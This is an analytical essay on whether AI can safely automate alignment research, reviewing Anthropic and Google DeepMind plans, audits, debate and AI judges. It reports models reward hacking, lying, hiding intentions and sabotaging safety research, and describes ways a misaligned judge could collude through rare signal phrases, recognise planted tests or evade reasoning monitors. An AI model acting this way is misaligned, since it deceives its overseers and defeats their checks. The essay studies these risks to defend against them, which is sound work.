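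Under this proposal, people wouldn't have to be able to check the research, but they would have to trust the system more. It would need good philosophical judgement and would have to try its best even on questions where nobody could tell if it hadn't. The reader expected ruling out serious misalignment to still be the hardest part. The proposal still requires the first research system to be trustworthy, and depends on developers being able to achieve this in a human-level system.

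The reader also questioned Bowman's prediction that Anthropic wouldn't give models full access to its code without a breakthrough in verifying their alignment. Without that access, engineers' time would continue to limit the pace of research, which the reader expected companies to find unacceptable. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. People still directed and reviewed the work, so Claude didn't have quite the access Bowman had ruled out, but the reader's prediction has held up better than Bowman's.

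### Bootstrapping from bad oversight

Anthropic used the word "bootstrapping" in *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems that its alignment team published in January 2025. One question was whether researchers could get good oversight "by bootstrapping from bad oversight".

The idea is to train AI assistants with an imperfect reward, *R*, such as the approval of human graders, then use the assistants to help make a better reward, *R*′. Developers repeat the process to get *R*″, and so on. Anthropic warned that a capable model may learn where *R* differs from the right answer and exploit the difference, like a student who knows which wrong answers the teacher will mark as correct.

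Suppose graders approve any answer that cites a source, even if the source doesn't support it. A critic trained on the same grades will learn to approve the same answers, and *R*′ will have the same flaw as *R*. For *R*′ to be better, the critic must have information the graders lack, such as the contents of the source, and an incentive to report it.

This is the bootstrapping objection applied to the training signal. Anthropic acknowledged this part of the objection as an open problem but didn't ask whether people could trust an AI researcher. It had less need to, because it was offering researchers what it called a "tasting menu" of problems rather than a plan.

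The same list includes a similar problem with AI monitors. A monitor may fail in exactly the cases that matter, because the model it is watching has tricked it or is colluding with it. A monitor that catches 99% of ordinary mistakes could therefore miss most sabotage.

### Catching misalignment instead of preventing it

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* gave a much clearer acknowledgement later in 2025. It was written in the first person on the company's alignment blog, but it reported that the idea already motivated major parts of Anthropic's safety research, so it is somewhere between a personal view and a company position.

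The author expected developers to give the first capable research agents alignment projects that later safety would depend on. If those agents were misaligned, developers would at best be unable to trust their most capable tools. At worst, they would trust the agents and fail to notice that they were sabotaging the research.

The author doubted that anyone would understand alignment well enough in time to be confident of preventing misalignment, so the essay proposes detecting it and trying again. Developers train a model and audit it by several largely independent methods. If they find a warning sign, they look for its cause, return to an earlier point in training and make a change. Once a model passes, they begin to use it but keep monitoring it.

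For this to work, the process has to end after a fairly small number of attempts, and a model that passes has to be very likely to be aligned. The two conditions are connected. Suppose each attempt has a probability *m* of producing a misaligned model, which passes all the audits with probability *q*, while aligned models always pass. If the developer keeps trying until a model passes, the chance that this model is misaligned is

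*mq* / (*mq* + 1 − *m*).

With *q* at 1% and *m* at 50%, that chance is about 1%, and the developer needs about two attempts on average. With *m* at 99%, the chance is about 50%, and the developer needs about 50 attempts. A developer whose models have failed dozens of times should therefore be suspicious of the first one that passes.

This calculation keeps *q* fixed, but the essay warned that repeated attempts could also raise *q*, because they select for models that evade the audits. With only two or three audit methods, even a few attempts could end in failure. According to the essay, developers with excellent versions of every method might be able to repeat the process thousands of times without weakening the audits much.

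As evidence that detection is feasible, the author wrote that researchers had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. This is weak evidence, because nobody would have a record of a case that every test missed. Better evidence comes from an Anthropic trial in which researchers used several independent methods to find facts about a model's alignment that ordinary behavioural tests had missed, although the author conceded that conditions were relatively favourable. Anthropic had also caught Claude 3.7 reward hacking on programming tasks during training and partly fixed the problem.

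The author also wanted researchers who knew all the audits to try to build a misaligned model that could pass them. If the researchers succeeded, developers would know the audits were inadequate, but developers would learn less from a failure, since a real misaligned model might differ from anything the researchers had tried.

The essay gives a reasoned reply to the equal-difficulty assumption, but only for systems at about the level of human experts. The author expected the method to start failing once AI became much better than people at reasoning about AI safety. By then, automated researchers should be available to help developers find other methods. The bumpers correspond to the starter motor in Stephen McAleese's petrol engine analogy, because developers need this outside push only once.

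The audits look for misaligned models rather than mistaken research, so they would do little about undetected research errors. The training the author had in mind also included rewards for outcomes. These give a model less reason to work in ways people can follow than the process-based training described in the 2023 statement would.

### A case for working on the hard parts now

In November 2025, an Anthropic researcher published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal memo. Bowman and Leike were among the colleagues who had commented on it. It describes current language models as mostly well aligned, but says this isn't very reassuring because developers haven't yet met the problems that might make alignment hard.

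People can still understand what current models do, so they can see whether a change in training has helped. Known cases of misalignment have also been easy to recognise, because the models often wrote their bad intentions in their reasoning. The author expected more capable models to hide their intentions better.

The author was still most worried about training AI to pursue goals over long periods, such as when running a business. Such training rewards gathering resources and influence. It may also create an agent with long-term goals, which then has a reason to behave well in training so that nobody changes those goals. Two years earlier, the author had put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this kind of training at 20–25%.

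A common answer is to use existing models as automated alignment researchers once the hard problems arrive. The author called this "a very good plan" but gave four reasons why people should work on those problems themselves in the meantime:

- Automation will be gradual, so people may still have to do much of the research when the hard problems arrive.
- Developers have to align the automated researcher, which might itself require solving some of the hard problems.
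- People who haven't worked on those problems won't know what to ask for, and can't give useful feedback on the results.
- The automated researcher may need more time than a race between companies allows.

The second reason is the bootstrapping objection, which, according to the document, depends on whether the hard problems arrive before or after models become good enough to automate the research. This is close to asking whether models reach the threshold for helping before the threshold for danger. The third reason is Wentworth's complaint about the ignorant client.

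The essay therefore acknowledges the objection without claiming to refute it. Its most promising suggestion is to look inside models. A more capable model can get better at acting aligned in a test, but it may still have to think about the test to do so. If so, interpretability could remain useful after behaviour stops being good evidence. This would help against scheming but not against undetected error.

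### Leike's reply

Leike was more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved*, an essay in his own newsletter. He probably wrote it around the end of 2025 or early in 2026, since he reviews 2025 and compares models as recent as Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, and GPT-5.2. The essay continues his 2022 argument, made before he joined Anthropic, for a minimal viable product for alignment.

He began with a fear that hadn't come true, that models would become deceptive as developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Early in 2025, he thought this was happening. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 set records for deception. He was nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he said "didn't age well".

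He trusted automated auditing, as in the Petri tests, more than any other measure, and Anthropic's models improved greatly on it between May and November 2025. Simple changes to the training data had also reduced one serious kind of misbehaviour, in which models pursue their goals by acting against people, to almost nothing.

The models might have been learning to recognise the audits. To test this, Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and the model became less aware and less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding misbehaviour, reducing it should have made the results worse. Leike concluded that awareness had some effect, but a small one compared with the overall progress. This is good evidence about one model, though an AI auditor and an AI judge could still share a blind spot.

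He replied to the bootstrapping objection that developers don't have to align a superintelligence directly. They only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He argued that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI researcher of human ability could too. Its makers could also read and understand its work, he said, since "it's our domain of expertise after all".

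Leike thus accepts that the first research system must be trustworthy, but he thinks making it so is easier than aligning a superintelligence, because people can establish that trust while they can still check the system's work. This rebuts the equal-difficulty assumption. Its weak point is that people can understand research without being able to tell whether it is right. Alignment experts have read one another's arguments for years and still disagree about basic questions.

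He also asked for more trust than he did in 2022, when "sufficiently aligned" meant only that a system would sometimes produce something helpful. People who trust a system more than themselves will presumably follow its advice in some cases where they would have decided otherwise. They can't settle those cases by reading the system's work, so they need good evidence about its motives and judgement.

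### Fuzzy tasks and the measurable part of the field

Leike conceded that Anthropic hadn't made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. His best guess was that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which researchers have answers. If thinking longer doesn't bring a model closer to the human answer, arguments from an AI helper probably won't bring a person closer to the truth either.

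Leike pointed out that automated alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task. He argued that this need not defeat the approach, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in much of the field. They can measure weak-to-strong supervision by the performance gap recovered, the alignment of released models by automated audits, and safeguards around untrusted models by automated attacks. In other areas, they could write a scoring guide, let agents optimise for it, and revise it until agents could no longer easily cheat.

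The two Anthropic studies of 2026 support him on problems with a score, and the Princeton group's experiment supports his critics on the rest.

Leike suggested several ways to manage without good research taste, meaning the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. Developers could train models on examples of it. They could also let agents try many ideas, keep only the most interesting results and have models replicate them many times. Or people could make these decisions themselves, which he said take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. But the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance, because a choice made in an afternoon can determine what a month of experiments measures.

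He gave more specific details than most about how far automation had already gone. Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code, running standard experiments, and reading most of the transcripts of model behaviour. In an informal poll, managers of Anthropic's alignment work said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep access to AI tools.

### The correlated-errors objection

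A long comment below *Alignment is not solved* identifies a risk that Leike's essay doesn't address. The commenter shares Leike's optimism that AI will soon speed up alignment research, but doesn't think the main obstacle is whether models have enough taste.

The commenter thinks science corrects itself largely because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. Copies of one model, or a few similar models, may not do this, so having a model replicate a result many times, as Leike suggested, adds little.

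The commenter also argued that research involves fuzzy judgements throughout, even in writing code. Leike's remedies depend on people being able to find the fuzzy part and check it, but it is impractical to double-check every small decision.

Suppose a project involves 200 such decisions, of which four are seriously wrong, and reviewers carefully check 20 at random. The chance that they miss all four errors is about 65%. To bring it below 5%, they would have to check slightly more than half of the decisions.

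Finally, the commenter expected models' judgement to get worse as they moved beyond human work. Mathematicians explain their proofs in ordinary language, so models have plenty of examples of good explanations. For work that no human has done, developers have no such examples and must rely more on people's preferences, which are a less reliable guide.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* makes much the same case at length. Leike's best defence is that humans would still read his automated researcher's work, and they make different mistakes from the model. That is a fair reply to the worry about shared errors, but only for the work people read. His essay therefore only partly answers the problem of undetected error, though the audits it proposes are a serious answer to scheming.

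### The company's position in June 2026

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in June 2026 that each version of Claude might eventually build the next without human involvement, as Axios reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Clark wrote *When AI builds itself* with Marina Favaro for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the company. The piece is written on Anthropic's behalf, apart from some quotations from employees.

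It includes evidence on whether AI is acquiring the judgement that automated research requires. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong path, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The figure for Opus 4.5, five months earlier, was 51%.

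The researchers had chosen badly in these cases. In 127 others where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Mythos Preview may therefore have been useful for second opinions but not ready to replace the people who asked for them. Anthropic said that people were still better at choosing problems, recognising dead ends and deciding which results to trust, the last of which is the judgement that premise 3 is about.

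Claude was also producing code faster than people could review it, so Anthropic had another Claude check every change for defects before the company merged it. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which makes it a useful but limited addition to human review.

Anthropic thought AI would probably come to do most of the work of AI development, while people set its direction and judged the results. It also considered full recursive self-improvement, and wrote that the outcome for alignment in that case was among the things it was least certain about. Models might prove aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people hadn't, or wise enough to stop if they couldn't find them. Or today's rare misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors" until people lost control.

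The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called the second possibility "a stark warning". In its next sentence, Anthropic said that people may be unable to build and verify the tools they would need to tell which of the two possibilities was happening. This point is at least as important for the bootstrapping objection. In terms of the earlier formula for compounding misalignment, developers might not know whether *a* was above or below 1 while their models were building the next generation.

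This acknowledgement by Anthropic covers undetected error as well as sabotage, since misalignment that people understand less and less could go unnoticed even if no model hides it. Anthropic didn't argue that the good outcome was more likely. It also didn't narrow the plan, since it expected people's role in AI development to keep shrinking.

### The option to pause

Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development, partly so that alignment research could catch up. Like the slowdown Pachocki proposed, a pause would give people more time to check the research, but it would not show that any of the objection's premises is false.

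The company's conditions were demanding. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. If a verification system existed, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause when other leading developers verifiably did the same.

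It thought one company could pause immediately but would achieve much less, mainly changing who was in front. In 2024 Bowman had described a stricter policy, under which Anthropic would stop scaling or releasing its models, whether or not anyone else did, if it couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate.

Anthropic also wrote that an agreement would have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it, and who decides. Its own uncertainty makes the starting condition hard to set. If nobody can tell whether misalignment is compounding, a pause that requires proof of it may start too late or never. Developers would need a trigger they could measure without having to detect compounding misalignment, such as the amount of research behind a new model that no person has checked.

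## How Google DeepMind's documents have answered

Google DeepMind's plan depends on AI systems judging other AI systems far more often than people could, even though the company, unlike OpenAI, has not made automated alignment research its main goal.

The company's fullest statement is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025). It describes how the company hopes to prevent severe harm from AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues called the paper a research agenda, with many problems still open.

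### A way to speed up research

Shah and colleagues agreed with OpenAI that developers should automate alignment research where feasible. But they saw automation as a way to accelerate the research "rather than as the primary aim".

The paper gives no direct reason for the difference, but the difference fits the rest of its approach. It says powerful AI might arrive by 2030, so it aims for an "anytime" approach, made up mostly of measures that a developer could quickly add to its existing training. An automated researcher that hasn't been built yet can't protect a developer at short notice.

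Another of their assumptions has the opposite implication. They found it plausible that automated AI research would keep accelerating, leaving people very little time to react. They wrote in the paper's summary that their approach "may involve AI taking on more tasks involved in AI safety", and in the section on acceleration that it "must also ultimately be significantly accelerated through AI assistance".

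They also assumed that AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, though not necessarily with time. Suppose a safety team has to renew its tests whenever research effort doubles. If automated researchers cut the doubling time from a year to a week, progress is just as smooth relative to effort, but the team has only a week to renew its tests. Shah and colleagues answered that AI would probably have to help with safety planning and monitoring too. The company would then rely most on AI for safety work when its models were changing fastest.

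The paper lists as a limitation that it doesn't fully cover the possibility of automated researchers developing future safety measures. It also sets aside superintelligence and "goal drift". It therefore narrows the plan, but only for a world where progress is slow enough for people to keep doing most of the research.

### How AI would help people judge AI

Shah and colleagues use "amplified oversight" for roughly what others call scalable oversight. Their goal is for a person to be able to judge an AI's output as well as if they understood every reason the AI had for producing it and could reflect on it without limit.

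In one of their examples, an AI writes a contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that it does what the client wanted, so a second AI looks for flaws and points to a few lines. A lawyer can quickly judge whether those lines are a problem. In a full debate, training rewards whichever AI convinces the judge.

The hope is that an honest debater wins by exposing the opponent's lies. If so, neither debater has to be trustworthy beforehand. This is an argument against premise 3, but it works only if refuting a lie is easier than telling one that nobody can refute. Shah and colleagues wrote that researchers were still trying to find out whether it is.

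A dishonest debater might win with an obfuscated argument, which breaks a claim into many smaller ones. At least one of these is false, but the dishonest debater doesn't know which. If one of 100 smaller claims is false, the honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but must still identify the false claim, and a random guess has a 1% chance of being right.

*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by Shah and Farquhar, describes a partial fix called prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent gives a probability for each step instead of choosing one to attack. If it gives each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%. To defend its conclusion, the dishonest debater has to say which estimate is unreasonable, but it can't because it doesn't know where its own error is.

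The experiments that Shah and colleagues reviewed in 2025 had mixed results. In two early studies with human debaters, debate didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In a later study, it helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Training models to debate themselves improved a judge's accuracy by about 4%. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate was not significantly better than asking the judge directly. It is unclear how well these set-ups represent people judging superhuman AI.

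Shah and colleagues acknowledged that people may also be systematically biased on fairly simple questions. They suggested modelling the biases and correcting for them, but this would require knowing what an unbiased answer looks like.

They otherwise left AI mistakes out of the paper because they expected ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to make severe harm from mistakes unlikely. This is reasonable for their example of an AI that overloads a power line, since everyone can see the damage. But a flawed honesty test causes harm when a developer trusts its result, and there may be no visible sign of the flaw before then. The paper mostly doesn't address undetected research errors.

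### An aligned model judges the next one

Even with good debates, people wouldn't have the resources to examine everything a powerful model does. Shah and colleagues therefore proposed using AI judges, which would need fewer resources, to score a model's outputs during training and monitor it in use. The judge would usually be weaker than the model it judged and might be misaligned too.

One "natural approach" to that problem, they wrote, is bootstrapping, in which each generation of AI judges the next. Combined with the rest of their plan, it would work roughly like this:

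1. People align a first model, A, with the best oversight they can afford.
2. The developer trains a more capable model, B. A scores B's outputs, and training pushes B towards outputs that score well.
3. When A is unsure, it passes the case to a more expensive form of oversight, such as a debate with a human judge.
4. Once the developer considers B aligned, B judges the next model, C.

The procedure resembles OpenAI's 2022 plan, except that A acts as a judge instead of a researcher. It assumes that the developer has already aligned A, so that A will "try its best" to judge well.

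Shah and colleagues wanted two lines of defence: training models to be aligned, and limiting the harm if that fails. They pointed out that bootstrapping suits the first, but the second has to allow for a misaligned judge. Precautions designed for other jobs may not help with this. For example, restricting which files a misaligned programming agent can change does not stop a judge from ignoring bad behaviour.

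Google DeepMind warned that an AI judge could collude with the model it judges. The simplest protection is to test judges' situational awareness and strategic reasoning, and use only those that aren't capable of colluding. More capable judges need other safeguards.

For those, Shah and colleagues relied on the fact that collusion has to be consistent to succeed. If a model misbehaves in the same way ten times, a judge that ignores each case half the time will let all ten through only about once in 1,000 tries. To have a 90% chance of hiding all ten, it has to ignore about 99% of such cases. A judge that does this should also miss bad behaviour the developer has planted as a test, if it can't tell the planted cases from real ones. They suggested making the planted cases by slightly modifying real data.

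These tests could still miss collusion that depends on a signal, such as a judge ignoring bad behaviour only when the output contains a certain rare phrase. If one output in 100,000 contains the phrase, a test set of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including it. Shah and colleagues thought it might be hard for the two models to coordinate on a signal. They also cited a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris to paraphrase outputs and remove irrelevant details so that fewer signals reach the judge.

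This at least partly rebuts the objection as it applies to sabotage by the judge, because it gives reasons why a developer could catch a bad judge without trusting it. It is weaker on honest errors. Shah and colleagues doubted that judges would generalise perfectly to new questions, so they wanted judges to ask for help when unsure, but that would not catch cases where a judge is confidently wrong.

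### The dispute over the judge's goal

A critic in the paper's online discussion complained that amplified oversight seemed to assume alignment "in so many places", for instance in giving a judge or debater the goal of finding the truth.

One of the paper's authors replied that this was wrong about the debaters. Debate is meant to be a game in which honesty is the winning strategy. The author said that theorems about these games come close to showing this, though they often show only that honesty always wins, not that no other strategy does. The theorems assume that the models are capable enough, not that developers can give them a goal. The author granted that training may not produce the behaviour the theory predicts. The author also agreed that the method assumes the judge wants the truth, but didn't see why that was a terrible assumption.

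The critic accepted the assumption for a human judge but called it "a wild assumption" for an AI judge. The critic thought the paper listed the problems with AI judges well, but disagreed with it about bootstrapping. The critic said that no fully aligned models exist or will exist any time soon. The critic also argued that bootstrapping would make a model at most as aligned as its predecessor, and probably less so, and that Goodhart's law would apply.

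The author thought it could go either way. A more powerful model might be better at finding inputs that would make it misbehave, so developers could train its successor on a wider variety of situations. The author also asked which measure would stop tracking what people care about, because without an answer the complaint seemed to be only that something could go wrong.

The critic didn't name a measure. The critic and the author then argued about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback works on today's models, which the critic considered the real point of disagreement. The author said it does, and the critic said it only hides problems.

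In terms of the earlier model of compounding misalignment, the critic thinks *a* is at least 1, and the author thinks it could be below 1. The author's mechanism could plausibly remove flaws that a judge recognises when it sees them, but not flaws that the judge shares. A fairly good answer to the author's question is that the measure is the judge's approval. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training increased human approval much more than accuracy, and the same could happen with an AI judge.

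### What happens if progress is fast

In July 2025, Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on the paper's assumptions, discussed them with Daniel Filan on episode 45 of Filan's podcast, AXRP. Filan imagined that DeepMind had to find new safety measures every three days, and then every day and a half, which would be too fast even for its staff. He asked whether AIs would then have to do much of the work.

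Albanie replied that automated safety research was "a fairly foundational component" if things were moving quickly, and "implicit in our plan" for such a scenario. He said the company was pursuing various approaches but would concentrate more on this one if AI development accelerated. By this account, the paper's narrowing of the plan would not hold if progress were as fast as its authors considered plausible.

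Albanie also raised the difficulty of "using one aligned assistant to align its successor". He thought it highly plausible that developers would be unable to make a strong safety case for continuing, and that this would hold up progress. Albanie clearly acknowledges the objection here, though he is one researcher speaking in an interview.

Stopping when nobody can justify the next step would be a sensible response, but the company would have to be willing to stop while competitors continued. It would also have to notice that its safety case was weak, and a safety case with an undetected error may look strong.

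### The team's work in 2026

In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a plan for controlling its own AI agents. One of the risks it lists is that agents could quietly degrade alignment or safety research, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*. The company therefore acknowledges the sabotage part of the objection.

The following month, Shah and Farquhar reviewed nearly two years of work by DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team. They still recommended the 2025 paper for the team's overall vision, and they didn't list automating alignment research as a goal. They described more modest automation, such as agents the team had built to quickly show researchers how a technique has changed a model's behaviour. The team also had Gram, a Petri-based automated auditing system that looks for sabotage and tries to find the cause. The review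 doesn't discuss the bootstrapping objection, but it didn't need to, since it proposes no large handover of alignment research.

Shah and Farquhar wanted to prepare for near-future Gemini models that "directly drive recursive AI research". The team had previously favoured conceptual methods that might work on superintelligence, but was now also working on the alignment of current Gemini models. It expected these to resemble the later models that would substantially speed up AI research, so it thought progress on aligning current models had a good chance of carrying over. This is a reason to doubt the equal-difficulty assumption, although Shah and Farquhar didn't present it as one.

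A bootstrapped judge has to be aligned already, so someone has to establish that it is. Shah and Farquhar wrote that automated audits are very tractable but may not matter for existential safety, while tests that a deceptive model couldn't fool would be hugely important but seem "very intractable". The team also tests models by giving them realistic opportunities for sabotage, based on situations from actual use. Shah and Farquhar guessed that these tests were unlikely to catch very competent schemers but might catch early ones.

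Newer models may make testing harder. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the company's new frontier model, which Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes as much more aware of being tested, though the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its results. The model can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. If such a model served as a judge, it might recognise planted examples of bad behaviour, which would make the tests for collusion less reliable.

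Shah and Farquhar also reported that giving human fact-checkers evidence gathered by AI helped them a lot. Adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust the AI too much, which reduced their overall accuracy.

MONA, another of the team's methods, is meant to work even when the overseer isn't very perceptive. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If training rewards it when the program passes, it may learn to write easy tests. MONA rewards the tests only for how useful the overseer expects them to be, whatever happens later. The agent has no incentive to prepare a cheat in one step that earns reward in a later one, even if the overseer would have missed it. It can still gain from a single step that fools the overseer, so MONA is a partial answer to premise 3.

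### Whether the objection moves to the judge

Giving automation a smaller role avoids the objection as long as people do the research. But a similar argument applies to AI judges. The developer uses their scores to help decide how to train the successor. Nobody can rely on an untrustworthy judge without checking its work, and people can't check most of that work. Shah and colleagues effectively accepted the last point when they turned to AI judges because human oversight was too expensive.

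Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work, which is making a particular AI system more aligned. He points out that a subtly misaligned system could do more damage in some of these types of work than in others. An AI judge used in training does direct alignment work.

An AI judge is easier to contain than an AI researcher, because it only has to give scores, while a researcher writes code and runs experiments. It can also be weaker than the model it judges, and developers can test it on cases where they know the answer. But a judge's scores usually go straight into training, while a person can read a research result before anyone uses it to train a model.

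People could check a random sample of the scores. If they check 3,000 and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong. Out of 100 million scores, that still allows for nearly 100,000 mistakes. These may do little harm if they are scattered at random, but if they all favour the same flaw, training may reinforce it. The checkers would also miss any mistakes they would make themselves.

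A weaker form of the objection therefore applies to the judge. The first judge can be simple enough for people to test thoroughly, so the process doesn't have to start with an AI they trust blindly. Later judges have the same problem as the chain of safety assessments, because each is only as reliable as the evidence its predecessors helped produce. Albanie's account implies that DeepMind would also need automated researchers if progress is fast, and the original objection would apply to them in full.
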